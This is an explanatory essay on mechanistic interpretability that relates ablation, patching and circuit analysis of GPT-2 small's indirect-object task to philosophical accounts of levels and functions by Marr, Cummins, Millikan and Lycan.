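# Choosing Levels of Description and Decomposition in Explaining Neural Network Behaviour

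## Levels, parts and functions in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters through many small corrections, each meant to bring the outputs closer to the ones the designers want. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to get from input to output. Its designers can know every parameter exactly and still be unable to explain how the network adds two numbers or produces the right form of a verb.

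Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such explanations inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, either the hypotheses or the decomposition may be wrong. Researchers can divide the same network into single neurons, larger blocks of its architecture, combinations that span several neurons, or pieces of its parameters. They also have to decide how abstractly to describe the result, for example as arithmetic on thousands of numbers or as a procedure for finding the subject of a sentence.

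### The parts an architecture supplies

The neuron is the smallest of the usual parts. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a parameter, adds the results and one further parameter, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that act in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. A neuron's output is called its activation and varies with the input, whereas its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

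A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which one can treat as a single vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each neuron is an axis of that space, but the space has many more directions than axes. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as one quantity.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

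h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention update alone. The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over positions in the text and adds in information from the positions with large weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position by itself: it expands the vector into a larger number of neurons, applies the nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream.

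Because every layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This sum can be broken down further into contributions from single neurons. In *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on heads and MLP neurons, a neuron's contribution to the stream is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector of parameters.

Although the architecture defines the terms of this sum, they are not independent, since what a late head adds depends on what earlier layers added to the stream it receives. The equation also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues approximate, for any one input, by a constant factor and some changes to neighbouring parameters. An architectural part also need not correspond to anything meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and attention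 heads, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A feature is a unit, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. They may pick it out by hand or with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a large set of candidate features.

### Ablation and patching

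Researchers test whether a unit matters by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Patching takes the unit's activation on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher can record the output of one attention head on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", insert it during the Colosseum run, and measure how far the model's output moves towards "Paris". *MURANO* (2026) describes both ordinary patching and path patching, which replaces only the information that passes from one chosen component to another.

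These experiments provide causal evidence, which is stronger than the observation that a neuron is active whenever the text mentions Paris. However, the researcher still has to decide which units to remove before running them. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists the granularity of the patch, the pair of prompts and the measure of behaviour among the factors that patching results depend on.

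### Which behaviour, which level, which parts

Papers often make three decisions at once: which behaviour to explain, at what level to explain it, and which parts to divide the network into.

Specifying the behaviour to be explained is harder than it sounds. In one common type of study, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers define the capacity of interest by a dataset of queries that exercise it. They then look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, that recovers the network's performance on that dataset. The dataset and the score therefore determine what is being explained. For example, suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A circuit that explains why the model produces "are" rather than "is", which is a matter of grammatical number, may be useless for explaining why it produces "are" rather than "were", which is a matter of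 tense.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives three sample claims about grammar, each at a different level. The first is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. The second is that it locates the subject, identifies the subject's number and then produces a matching verb. The third is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. The third claim also involves a choice of parts, because a researcher working at the same level of detail could have said that a direction encodes the number. The second claim is compatible with either.

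### Composition and abstraction

The word "level" refers to two relations. One is composition, in which neurons are parts of an MLP, the MLP is part of a layer, and the layer is part of the network. The other is abstraction, in which descriptions of the same thing differ in how much detail they leave out.

Composition ranks two things only when one contains the other. An attention head and the MLP neurons next to it do not contain each other, so composition does not rank them. *Levels of Organization*, a philosophical paper on the life sciences, goes further and argues that the concepts of scale and composition can serve every purpose for which people invoke levels of this kind.

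The best-known account of abstraction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who illustrates it in *Vision* (1982) with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, and buying an item and returning it leaves the total at zero. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals, starting from the rightmost digit and carrying. The level of implementation covers the wheels or transistors that run the algorithm. An algorithm can be implemented in different physical ways. A child with a pencil may follow the same one as the register, and Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction toy, that runs a standard algorithm for never losing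 at tic-tac-toe.

All three descriptions concern the whole register. The carrying procedure is not a component of addition in the way that a cog is a component of the machine. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) state in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that Marr distinguished levels of analysis, not levels of organisation, which place wholes above their parts. One can therefore ask for the computation, algorithm and implementation of an entire language model, or of a single head that copies names from earlier in the text. "Moving up a level" may mean describing a larger piece of the network or describing the same piece in less detail.

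Marr's division into levels is open to revision. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, counted four levels, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. A blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, objects that he was still guilty of what the philosopher William Lycan calls "two-levelism", because brains and computers have many levels of mechanism. Philosophers also disagree about the computational level. Some think it only states the phenomenon that the other levels explain, while Bechtel and Shagrir think it explains why this function suits the system's environment.

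*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a good example of an explanation that names no parts of the network. When asked to count the letters in a list, the language model GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29. The explanation is that a network trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text, and 30 presumably occurs in text more often than 29. This accounts for the odd pattern of errors but doesn't explain how the network counts, so it would not help an engineer who wanted to know which component to change.

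Ku and colleagues place patching at the level of implementation, and He and colleagues find that most interpretability research has addressed implementation. Researchers nevertheless use such results to argue that a network uses a particular algorithm. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from neurophysiological findings, particularly without a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent. He compared this to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which cannot be done.

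### Two neurons and two directions

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much can depend on the choice of parts, even with the behaviour and the level held fixed. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons without any nonlinear function:

h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, y = h1 + h2.

For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the activations are (4, 2) and the output y is 6. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output to 2, and setting h2 to zero lowers it to 4. Both neurons seem to matter, h1 twice as much as h2.

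The same activations can also be divided by direction. The vector (4, 2) equals 3 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), and removing a direction means subtracting its term. Removing the (1, 1) term leaves activations of (1, −1) and an output of 0, while removing the (1, −1) term leaves (3, 3) and an output that is still 6. Only the (1, 1) direction affects the output, and its coefficient, 3, is x1. The coefficient of (1, −1) is x2, which cancels when the network adds h1 and h2.

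| Intervention | Activations (h1, h2) | Input that would produce them | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | x1 = 3, x2 = 1 | 6 |
| Set h1 to zero | (0, 2) | x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 2 |
| Set h2 to zero | (4, 0) | x1 = 2, x2 = 2 | 4 |
| Remove direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0 |
| Remove direction (1, −1) | (3, 3) | x1 = 3, x2 = 0 | 6 |

The discrepancy arises because ablating either neuron has the same effect as changing both inputs at once, while removing a direction sets one input to zero and leaves the other unchanged, as the column of equivalent inputs shows.

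Patching is misleading in the same way. If x1 stays at 3 and x2 is raised to 5, the activations are (8, −2) and the output is still 6. But inserting the new h1 into the original run gives an output of 10, and inserting the new h2 instead gives 2, which makes it look as though x2 affects the output through both neurons.

The neuron results correctly predict what happens if a neuron fails, so they would be useful to someone who planned to delete neurons to save memory. But using them to work out which information determines y gives the wrong answer.

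The output shows that (1, −1) is irrelevant, but it does not establish (1, 1) as the right direction to pair with it. The vector (4, 2) also equals 6 × (1, 0) minus 2 × (1, −1). Removing the (1, 0) term gives an output of 0 and removing the other gives 6, as before. Choosing (1, 1) requires a further condition, for example that the two directions be perpendicular.

### Why neurons can be special

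The neurons in the example are arbitrary because it has no nonlinear function. One could replace them with g1 = x1 and g2 = x2 and set y = 2 × g1. Every input would still give the same output, but ablating one neuron would give 0 and ablating the other would change nothing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with completely different axes.

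The rewriting fails when a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, then h1 and h2 are 4 and −2. A ReLU turns them into 4 and 0, and the output is 4. A ReLU on g1 and g2 leaves both unchanged, and the output is 2. The two networks now differ because the ReLU cuts off negative values along different axes in each. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and they generally use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a layer. The hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not, since no operation there singles out particular axes.

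*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experimental evidence that the form of the activation function determines which directions are privileged, and that learned representations tend to align with those directions.

That still does not make neurons the right units. In the small network with the ReLU, the output continues to depend only on the (1, 1) direction, because the last step adds the two activations with equal weight. But the ReLU changes what that direction represents. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 its amount is 3, which equals x1 as before, but for x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 its amount is 2, which does not. Explaining the difference requires mentioning that the ReLU has set the second neuron to zero. An adequate account of even this network therefore uses the direction to describe what the output depends on and the neurons to describe the effect of the ReLU.

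Elhage and colleagues stress that in larger networks, a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated properties of the input. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether later layers could learn to undo a random rotation of an earlier one. It concludes that the basis matters, but that no unique basis is necessary for the same accuracy. Using larger architectural parts as units does not help much either. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic, that whole layers are too coarse, and that some representations may be spread over several layers.

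A neural network's architecture provides candidates for the parts of an explanation but does not determine which ones to use. An ablation can produce a clear result for whichever candidate the researcher picks, which leaves open what justifies that choice and whether another would have changed the conclusion.

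## Cummins on explaining a capacity by analysing it

Researchers often name the parts of a network after what they do, calling one attention head a "name mover" and another an "induction head", much as a biologist calls the heart a pump. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave an account of what such descriptions mean and when they explain anything. He was writing about organisms, minds and machines in general, but his account doesn't require any particular kind of part, so one can apply it to attention heads and neurons too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* treats it as one of two prominent early approaches, alongside Ernest Nagel's.

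### Two assumptions about functions

Cummins rejected two assumptions that almost everyone working on functions made when he wrote. The first was that scientists assign a function to something in order to explain why it is there, as when they say that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. The second was that a thing performs its function by having effects that help a larger system carry out some activity or stay in some condition.

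The first assumption faces a problem that Carl Hempel had already noticed. Suppose a vertebrate needs circulation and a heart would provide it. It doesn't follow that the vertebrate has a heart, because an artificial pump would also do. The argument would be valid with the added premise that only a heart could provide circulation, but that premise is false. Cummins has a more basic objection, that what a heart does is not among the causes of its being there and so cannot explain its presence. Similarly, the length of a building's shadow doesn't explain the building's height, even though we can calculate the height from it. Artefacts are an exception, since a designer's beliefs about what a part will do help to cause its presence. Cummins argues that functions in science instead explain what the containing system can do.

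The second assumption needs a rule for deciding which effects count, because a heart has many. It circulates blood, but it also makes the circulatory system noisy. Hempel proposed counting the effects that keep an organism in proper working order. But being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, so the proposal relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. Replacing working order with health or survival doesn't help. Some salmon die because their reproductive organs function properly, and adrenaline helps overweight people lose harmful fat although that is not its function. Survival of the species is a better criterion, but Cummins argues that we would still say pigeons' wings have the function of enabling them to fly even if flying no longer helped to maintain the species.

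### Subsumption and analysis

Cummins starts instead from how scientists use functions in explanations. Anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump, so a function involves a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. He describes two strategies for explaining dispositions.

Subsumption shows that a disposition is an instance of general laws. For example, some objects rise when released under water. Any such object weighs less than the water it displaces, and by Archimedes' principle the water pushes it upwards with a force equal to the weight of that water, so the net force is upwards and the object rises. This explanation uses only one fact about the object and general laws, and it does not depend on whether the object has parts.

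The analytical strategy breaks a disposition down into other dispositions. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task, and doing these tasks in a certain order produces it. Cummins says that the exercise of the smaller capacities must be "programmed", meaning that a flow chart could specify how they are organised. Nobody needs to have written the program. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, he argues that subsumption suits changes of state, while capacities, which psychologists mainly want to explain, call for analysis.

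A worker on the line can do many things, and his function is whichever of them the explanation of the line's capacity uses. If the line makes two products, his ability to weld may be essential to one and irrelevant to the other. Cummins therefore defines functions relative to an analysis. An item x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to do G, if and only if:

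1. x is able to do F in s; and
2. A explains appropriately and adequately how s can do G, and relies in part on x's ability to do F.

For the heart, F is pumping, s is the circulatory system, and G is transporting food, oxygen and wastes. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification because everyone already has this analysis in mind.

### Heart sounds and the three marks of an interesting analysis

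The definition seems to allow that the heart has the function of making noise. Cummins constructs an analysis that would support this, and its claims are presumably true. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, these sounds combine into a characteristic noise, and the system can vary the tempo of the noise because the heart can beat at different rates.

Cummins replies that such an analysis has little explanatory interest. An analysis is more interesting if the capacities it appeals to are less sophisticated than the one it explains, if they are different in type, and if their organisation is relatively complex. The first two features go with the third, because the more the parts' capacities differ from the capacity being explained, the more their organisation has to contribute. For example, a machine that can only store ones and zeros may, with the right program, solve logic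 problems. In the circulatory case, the system makes noise because its parts do, and there is hardly any organisation to describe. Explaining the noise by subsumption instead would lose little.

Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree and that some may find it "philosophically disappointing". The heart could even count as a noise-maker in a psychological explanation that relied on its regular thumps.

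Some descriptions of neural networks resemble the account of heart sounds. Every head adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can estimate how much each head adds to the score of the correct answer and observe that the contributions approximately sum to the total. This explains a high score only as a sum of smaller contributions to the same score. The description explains more once it includes what each head does to produce its contribution and which other heads it depends on.

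### Analysing a capacity and dividing a system

On an assembly line, each step of the analysis corresponds to a component. This correspondence is common in artefacts because it makes them easier to repair, but it doesn't hold in general. Cummins (1983) extended his account to psychological abilities such as calculating and speaking a language. A later paper, *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"*, separates functional analysis, which divides a capacity, from componential analysis, which divides the system that has it. A cook's capacity to bake a cake breaks down into other capacities of the whole cook. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper has to multiply 2 by 7 and add 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the person can do either. Conversely, a computer has components whose capacities don't appear in an analysis of what the whole computer can do.

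In interpretability, then, finding a plausible algorithm does not show that a network has a head for each step, and a list of important heads may not correspond to the steps of any algorithm. Cummins still says that a complete theory must show how the system realises the capacity. Without that, he says, we have no reason to think the analysis describes how this system does the task rather than how some system could do it.

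Side effects can help us choose between analyses. Cummins compares two machines that multiply correctly, one by the method taught in schools and one by repeated addition. The second takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The first takes about as long for both, since 12 and 24 have the same number of digits. Speed is therefore evidence of which procedure a machine uses, even though it isn't part of the capacity to multiply.

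### How GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues give an analysis detailed enough to compare with Cummins' account. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

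The capacity that Wang and colleagues mainly explain is GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object ("Mary") over the subject ("John"). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the indirect object's score minus the subject's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model preferred the correct name on 99.3% of prompts, although it gave that name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right. The gap between 99.3% and 79.7% probably arises because preferring "Mary" to "John" is easier than producing "Mary" when every other token is a competitor.

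"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes a three-step procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. The circuit said to carry it out contains 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Heads | What they can do | What uses their output |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about a token to the position after it | Induction heads |
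| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | Carry this information to the end of the prompt | Name movers, which then attend less to "John" |
| Name movers (three) | Copy the name they attend to | The model's output |
| Negative name movers (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The model's output |
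| Backup name movers (eight) | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing | The model's output |

In Cummins' terms, a name mover has the function of copying names relative to this account of why the model prefers the indirect object. His first condition is that the head can copy names. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing what each name mover would add to the output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

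The second condition, that the whole account is adequate, is harder to test. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages from similar prompts that contained three unrelated names. These averages keep the prompt's grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance by this measure of faithfulness.

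The account does well on the first of Cummins' three marks, because detecting a repeated token and copying a name are simpler than identifying an indirect object. However, Wang and colleagues don't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they didn't analyse the MLPs. The model can usually do the task with any one MLP removed, except the first, but it fails if all the later ones are removed. Some of the sophistication may therefore lie in unanalysed parts of the model.

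It does better on difference in type. A grammatical capacity depends on heads that deal with repetition, position and copying, none of which requires a notion of an indirect object. Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the S-inhibition heads receive more information about where "John" first occurred than about which name it was. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from other prompts. When the first occurrence was in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the position was the same but the name was different, it fell by less than 8% as much. The name movers differ less in type, since copying a name is fairly close to the capacity being explained.

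The organisation is moderately complex. Heads in earlier layers affect where later heads attend, so their order and connections matter, unlike in the account of heart sounds. But it has only three steps, which is few compared with a program that solves logic problems.

A rival procedure is to output whichever name is not the subject of the last clause. On the original prompts, it always gives the same answer as discarding repeated names. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. Discarding repeated names then leaves no name to output, while the grammatical rule still gives "Mary". The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. Like the timing of the multiplying machines, these mistakes are evidence about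 the procedure, and they suggest that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But it still ranked "Mary" higher on about 77% of the altered prompts, so detecting duplicates cannot be the whole procedure.

Later work has kept some of the heads but revised the functions assigned to them. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model to hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives them the more general function of lowering the score of a token that earlier components were already predicting and that appears in the text. It also finds that they help the model compensate when the name movers are missing, because they then have less to suppress, and that the backup name movers compensate by a different mechanism. Other researchers have repeated the analysis with different settings and found that some of its conclusions depend on those settings.

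### Kidneys, backup heads and the limits of ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once and were surprised to see the logit difference fall by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, so someone who saw only this experiment might conclude that the name movers contribute very little.

Cummins discusses a similar case in his criticism of Nagel, who thought that a thing's function must be necessary for the activity it serves. The left kidney's function is to remove wastes from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney does not need the left one for this. If functions had to be necessary, discovering the right kidney would have shown scientists who knew only about the left one that they were wrong about its function. Cummins' definition avoids this consequence because it requires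 the kidney's capacity to be part of a correct explanation of how the body removes wastes.

An ordinary ablation comes closer to testing Nagel's condition. It measures whether the network can do without a unit when the activations of other units can change in response. A large effect shows that the network depends on the unit in that situation, but doesn't show what the unit does. A small effect could mean that the unit has no function, or that it has one that other units can take over.

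*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this compensation, which researchers call self-repair. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Testing units one at a time can fail to distinguish a backup unit from an irrelevant one. Suppose unit P contributes 3 to an output, unit B contributes 3 only when P contributes nothing, and unit N never contributes anything. The output is 3, and it stays 3 if we remove any one unit. Once P is gone, removing B lowers the output to 0, while removing N has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, output derivative and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant unit, so no score based on these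 measurements could distinguish them.

Their method removes a chosen set of heads S and compares each remaining unit's effect with its effect in the intact model:

score of u = (size of u's ablation effect without S) − (size of u's ablation effect with S present).

In the example, B scores 3 and N scores 0 when P is removed. When the name movers were removed from GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, and chance would give 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

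This evidence is a little circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backup heads by removing the name movers and seeing which others then mattered. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Gong and colleagues held the heads their method selected at their original outputs while removing the name movers, and performance dropped sharply. The method still requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first.

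Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it head by head in another model, Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the compensation was imperfect.

Both kidneys normally filter blood, but the backup heads do not normally carry out the copying. Whether they have a function therefore depends on which capacity we are explaining. We may not need to mention them to explain how the intact model prefers "Mary", but we do to explain how it still prefers "Mary" after losing its name movers.

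Measures of faithfulness can overlook this difference. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the proposed circuit's was off by 0.46. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly after losing the same heads. The proposed circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the explanation was still incomplete by their own test.

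### Does the account grant functions too freely?

Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the view that functions depend on history, objects that Cummins' definition would give rain clouds the function of watering crops. Rain helps to explain how crops grow, so clouds fit easily into an analysis of crop growth. Cummins can reply that this analysis would score badly on his three marks. But that answer is incomplete, because the marks measure how interesting an analysis is, and an account of clouds, soil and roots might be fairly sophisticated.

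In interpretability, the choice between several analyses matters more than whether a head *really* has a function, and using Cummins' marks to make that choice can lead to surprising results. Two analyses of the two-neuron network discussed earlier are both true. In the first, the neurons add and subtract the inputs, and x2 then cancels. In the second, one direction carries x1 and the output doubles it. The first does better on Cummins' marks because it has more organisation and explains doubling by operations of a different type. The second is better for someone who wants to know which information determines the output. The definition requires an adequate analysis but doesn't specify which division into parts makes an analysis adequate, so the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation and on further evidence.

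### Malfunction and the history of a part

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function. Millikan, Karen Neander and others argue that Cummins cannot allow this, because his definition requires an item to be able to perform its function. They instead define functions by history, so the heart's function is what natural selection favoured hearts for doing, whether or not a particular heart can do it.

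Cummins partly anticipates the objection. He accepts that a safety device that cannot prevent accidents may still have the function of preventing them, in the sense that its designers intended it to. He sets this use aside because brains and societies have no designers, or none whose intentions a scientific theory should rely on. His defenders can add that a capacity is always a capacity to do something under certain conditions. A failing heart may pump well with medication. The usual analysis of circulation applies to this patient too, and explains why both the heart and the circulation need help.

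McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agrees with Cummins that functional analysis explains capacities but thinks history should limit which functions we assign. Even if mutations occur at random, which ones persist depends partly on what the resulting organs do. If a more efficient heart helps animals catch prey, its function helps explain why later generations have it. On this view, the pigeon example shows only that a function need not contribute to survival now, since flight helped pigeons survive in the past.

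McClamrock also remarks that when an individual learns, what a structure does may affect the structure itself. This applies to neural networks. Each correction during training depends on how the parameters affect the output, so what a head did at one stage helps explain what it is like later. Cummins' claim that a function is causally irrelevant to an item's presence is therefore doubtful for trained networks, but his account of analysis doesn't depend on it.

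The two views can disagree about the backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If they are right, these heads gained their ability partly by compensating during training, and McClamrock could call compensating their function, but he could not if the ability is an accident. Cummins's answer is the same in both cases, so researchers can use his account when they have the finished network but no record of its training.

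A historical account is more useful for describing what has gone wrong. If someone compresses a network and a name mover loses its ability to copy, it seems natural to say that the head is broken. But on the prompts in which both names occur twice, the heads may be doing what they always do, while the procedure they carry out gives the wrong answer. Saying that the model malfunctions here assumes that it was supposed to identify indirect objects, rather than names that occur once.

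### Are functional analyses only sketches of mechanisms?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* explains that philosophers of mechanism generally think of a working part as an activity together with the object that carries it out. A list of activities without the objects would then be only a sketch. On this view, the three-step procedure for GPT-2 small is a sketch, and the account of the heads fills in some of the missing detail.

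In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) replies by generalising Craver's standards for good mechanistic explanations to other kinds of model. He argues that analyses of Cummins' kind can meet these standards without identifying components. In *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, he adds that mechanistic explanations are only one kind of causal explanation, so an explanation can describe a system's causal structure without being mechanistic. Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, also criticises the sketch proposal for overlooking difficulties about the practice of cognitive psychology and the nature of its models.

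*Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology* distinguishes functional analysis as a way of explaining from functional analysis as a way of investigating. Knowledge of the brain may help psychologists to identify functional components even if the finished explanation doesn't mention the brain. Something similar seems true of GPT-2 small. Much of the evidence that the model detects duplicates comes from experiments on heads, which also revealed that it uses positions, a detail missing from the three steps. Yet the procedure can explain, without mentioning heads, why repeating both names causes mistakes. Another model could follow the same procedure with a different arrangement of heads. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these attended to the two names.

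The examples therefore support Piccinini and Craver's view of how to test an analysis more strongly than their view of what makes it explanatory. Cummins largely accepts their point about testing, since he requires an analysis to end in capacities that the system demonstrably realises. It is less clear where the analysis should end. A name mover is a component of the circuit, but it is also a system whose parameters can explain its capacity to copy names, and William Lycan argues that what counts as function and what counts as structure changes with each move between levels.

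## Lycan on why function and structure are relative to a level

If we compared a name mover head to a computer, copying names would be its software, and the parameters that do the copying would be its hardware. Philosophers of mind once relied heavily on the same comparison for the mind. Faye, in *Functionalism, mechanisms, and levels of reality*, explains that Hilary Putnam likened the mind to software, which suggests that the same mind could run on biological or non-biological material. Psychologists would then study a single functional level, and neuroscientists the single structural level beneath it.

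William Lycan argued against this picture in *Form, function and feel* (1981) and in his book *Consciousness* (1987), which has a chapter called "The Continuity of Levels of Nature". He agreed with Putnam that functions are central to the mind, but he denied that there are only two levels, even in a computer. A Python programmer, for example, can treat the interpreter that runs the program as machinery, but the interpreter is itself a program. The processor carries out its instructions using logic gates, which are made of transistors. The line between software and hardware is useful to people who buy computers, but it is only one of several divisions in this series between a function and the structure that performs it.

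### One item, two descriptions

Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out Lycan's alternative. An entity A has a function, and its structure consists of several smaller entities, the Bs. Each B also has a function and a structure, which consists of Cs, and so on down. "Function" and "structure" are therefore relative to a level. A heart muscle cell is part of the heart's structure, but it also has a function, contraction, which the proteins inside it carry out.

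Lycan combines this hierarchy with a method called homuncular functionalism, whose basic idea he credits to Daniel Dennett. Psychologists explain an ability by positing several homunculi, or "little people", each with a simpler job. They then explain each homunculus by positing still simpler ones. A homunculus that could do everything the whole person does would explain nothing, but the method avoids this problem if each one's job is simpler than the ability it helps to explain.

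This is close to Cummins' functional analysis, with two differences. Cummins defines functions relative to an analysis, whereas Lycan takes a function to be a purpose that natural selection has established. Lycan also thinks the homunculi are real, each at some level of nature. He defines a level as a "nexus of interesting lawlike generalizations", which Johnson notes is not a precise criterion.

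### From recognising faces to photosensitive chemicals

Lycan illustrates the method with an invented account of how someone might recognise a face and say the person's name. The process starts only if the input is a face seen from the left, the right or the front. A viewpoint locator determines which view it is, and an analyser encodes the features relevant to that view. A "librarian" compares the code with those in memory. If it finds a match, it reads the attached identification tag and passes it to a "public relations officer", which instructs a motor routine to say the name.

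Each component has components of its own. The analyser might consist of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that encodes each square in binary. The scanner might consist of a light meter and a device that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter uses photosensitive chemicals. So the scanner is part of the analyser's structure, while scanning is the function that the light meter and the reporting device perform together.

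Lycan uses the same example to argue that purposiveness comes in degrees. It seems natural to say that a face recogniser is *for* recognising faces, and still fairly natural to say that a scanner is for encoding squares, but a photosensitive chemical simply changes when light strikes it. Because the change is gradual, there is no sharp boundary between purposive mind and purposeless mechanism. Lycan adds that in a single organism these degrees correspond "rather nicely to levels of nature", because natural selection is more likely to explain what the larger components do.

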